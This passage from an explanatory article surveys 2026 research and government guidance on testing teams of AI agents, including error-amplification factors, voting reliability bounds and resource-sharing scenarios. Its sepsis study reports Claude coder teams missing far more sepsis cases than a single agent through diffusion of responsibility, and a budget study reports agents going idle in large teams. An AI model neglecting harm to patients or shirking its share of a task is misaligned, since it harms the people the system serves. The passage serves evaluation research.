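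The 17.2 cannot mean that a team makes 17 times as many mistakes. The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every task would have a factor of only 1.87. The 17.2 doesn't show errors passing between agents either, because the separate agents never read one another's work. Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for this arrangement, so it is hard to see what extra work the factor measures. After they accounted for other features of the teams, the trace-level factor had no significant relationship with performance (p = 0.658).

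Most users want to know whether the team will fail more often than one agent would, and the task-level factor measures this. But an average over tasks hides large differences. For a manager with workers, the factor was 0.57 on financial analysis and 1.66 on planning in the game Minecraft. The financial work divided into regulatory news, company filings and operations, which agents could research at the same time. In one planning example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three steps. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used its tokens on messages.

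Neither factor tracks a particular error, so neither can replace a measure of how far an error spreads downstream. Success rates also leave out any harm that isn't scored. A team that completed the company report would count as successful if the marker checked only the 25%.

### Eight coders and a hospital ward

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for harm that ordinary success scores would miss. They asked for a program that decides whether to treat intensive-care patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

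The agents couldn't meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating only 27 of those and discharging everyone else would already cost $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to favour.

In the single-agent version, one coder did everything. In the team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each part to a coder. The coders couldn't message one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

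With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer who tested a Mythos team only on news would have had no warning of its result on sepsis.

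Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which in people means that each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had another model read the records of the sepsis runs and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of the difference in safety remained after accounting for these actions:

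| Accounting for | Single agent's lead over the team |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 24 points |
| Testing | 18 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 17 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 4 points |

Attempts to fix the program fell the most. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the missing repairs caused the gap. The model that read the records had each run's final result beforehand, so it may have searched the bad runs more thoroughly for neglect, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. On the news task, the same actions consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

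Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most effective approach combined two changes: the manager first wrote a safety specification, and one coder, the safety lead, was made responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. Together these raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points and the specification alone added 15.

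A team given such instructions might do better only because the instructions mention safety. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore also tested a single agent with two extra sentences making it responsible for the system's safety. They used the range between the single-agent results with and without those sentences as the target for the teams. They checked the worst tenth of runs as well as the average, since a team can do well on average and still occasionally fail badly.

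The single agent is a chosen baseline, not a correct answer. A team that caught fewer sepsis cases also spent less, as one of its two goals required. The experiment shows that dividing the work changed how a model weighed those goals, which a hospital would want to know. But if the single agent had also neglected patients, the comparison would not have revealed a problem. The study covers only Claude models, so the size of the gap in other models is unknown.

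### One agent for each person

The coders worked for the same client, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people who need the same limited resource. They compared a single agent serving everyone (a coordinator) with teams in which each person had a separate agent. They tested 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five models, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

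For Claude Opus 5, the results were:

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team that can communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a budget of tokens | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, with details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

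In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or booking for which one person had made a specific request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Some of these failures resemble diffusion of responsibility. In the shared-budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. An evaluator could therefore learn little about a team of sixteen by testing a team of four. Adding an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every team size.

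A log of sent messages would overstate how often the personal assistants were exposed to the special request. Before an agent placed the order, someone had sent it the request in 94% to 99% of cases, but the request had entered the text the agent was working from in only 47% to 67%. When it had, the order met the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

To test whether unread messages had caused runs to fail, Paliskara and colleagues repeated those runs. Opus 5 succeeded in 45.5% of unchanged reruns, because results vary from run to run. It succeeded in 73.1% when the ordering system refused to complete an order until the agent had read its messages. Without the unchanged reruns, the whole 73.1% would have been credited to that requirement.

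Letting agents message each other doesn't always help a team. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messaging and 69.5% with it. The agents without messaging still shared patient notes and the calendar. To learn what messages contribute, a developer has to test the team without them, much as the exposure-matched baseline does for a planted error.

Comparing a team with a single agent is the best of these methods for finding a problem nobody predicted, but it can still miss rare ones. If a team fails badly in 1% of runs, 30 runs have a 26% chance of including at least one bad failure. Doing more runs takes a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that one pass through 74 of their scenarios with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

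### How often could the team fail?

A test measures the failure rate on its own questions, but users may ask for something else. Engineers call the mix of requests that a system receives its operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calculates a range for a team's failure rate that allows for uncertainty about both this mix and the agents.

Their method starts by dividing requests into types of similar difficulty. If a log contains M requests, of which m are of one type, the expected share of that type lies between

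m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s sets how much allowance to make for a short log. With s = 2, a log in which 8 of 10 requests are difficult gives a range of 67% to 83%. If 80 of 100 are difficult, the range narrows to 78% to 80%.

Next, they estimate a range for each agent's failure rate on each type of request. They then write down which combinations of failures would make the team fail, and calculate the team's rate at both ends of the range. For three agents and a vote, the formula is

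team's failure rate = v + (1 − v) × probability that at least two agents fail

where v is the failure rate of the program that counts the votes. The team can never fail less often than v, however many agents vote.

The researchers applied this to agents that read the hazard codes for chemicals from saved pages of the European Chemicals Agency. Three different models read the pages for nine substances ten times each. None failed on the two substances with a single code. On the other seven, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, in 30 of 70. They assumed that 80% of requests would be for substances with several codes:

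| System | Estimated failure rate per request | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% | 69% to 99.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% | 26% to 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% | 1% to 2% |
| Vote among all three | 3.6% to 6.2% | 53% to 70% |

By this estimate, a vote among the three models is safer than the middle model alone but no safer than the best one, because the two weaker models can outvote the best. If the vote-counting program failed on 5% of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

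The vote failed only once in the 90 actual runs. A server error had caused the loss of a Gemini call, so a code counted only if both remaining agents reported it, and one of them omitted a code. The formula didn't include this case. Anyone listing the ways a team can fail may miss one, and the calculated range then doesn't account for it.

### Why copies can't outvote a shared mistake

Tunctürk and colleagues also point out that copying the final agent can't protect against an error that all the copies receive. Suppose several approving agents vote on the company report, and the draft has a 5% chance of containing a wrong figure that none of them can check. When the draft is correct, each approver independently makes a mistake 10% of the time.

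| Approving agents | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 3 | 7.7% |
| 9 | 5.1% |

Adding approvers removes nearly all of their own mistakes but can't bring the total below 5%, while giving one approver access to the accounts could. The chemical experiment didn't test this, because every agent read a saved page that the researchers had already fixed.

Agents can also fail together without an upstream error. Tunctürk and colleagues account for this by assuming that some of the best agent's failures have a cause that affects all three agents. This leaves out failures shared only by the two weaker agents, which are enough to lose a vote. At the upper ends of the estimates for substances with several codes, those two agents fail on 12.9% and 43.7% of requests. If their failures are independent, both fail on 5.6% of requests. If the worse agent fails whenever the better one does,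 both fail on 12.9%, so the range of 3.6% to 6.2% is not a guaranteed limit.

The evidence is also thin, because ten readings of the same page are not independent tests. When the researchers counted each substance once, the range for the vote widened to 4.8% to 40.7%, and the range for GPT-5-mini to 0.4% to 33.5%. Nine substances are too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is more reliable. The wide ranges are still useful, since an average score alone would have hidden how weak the evidence is.

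Like REPA, this method would miss the footnote about the purchase unless someone had thought to list it. It also treats each request as separate, so it would not detect agents that do less as their team grows.

### What official guidance asks for

Testing each agent separately is not enough, and government guidance increasingly reflects this. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Its follow-up for Australia's industry department, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists multi-agent evaluation as one of the gaps in the methods and infrastructure that controls depend on.

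Reid and colleagues also distinguish systems by who controls the agents. A company that runs every agent can carry out all the tests described here. When several companies' agents interact under agreed rules, no company can run the whole system alone, so they would have to arrange joint tests. On the open internet, nobody can assemble the full system in advance to test it.

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, asks organisations to test before deployment whether agents complete tasks accurately, follow policies and use tools properly. It then recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, because nobody can anticipate every risk. In the May 2026 version, IMDA added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks. According to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update*,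 IMDA warns there that testing agents individually can't predict everything they will do together.

The Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have also issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers risks from a system's components, its connections to other systems and the later use of its outputs. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the guidance concentrates on systems of several agents working together.

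Detailed testing standards are still in preparation. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) said in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agent-based applications. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists research on measuring and evaluating such systems among its current work. A January notice in the Federal Register (2026) asked the public for case studies and recommendations on agent security, partly to help develop evaluation methods.
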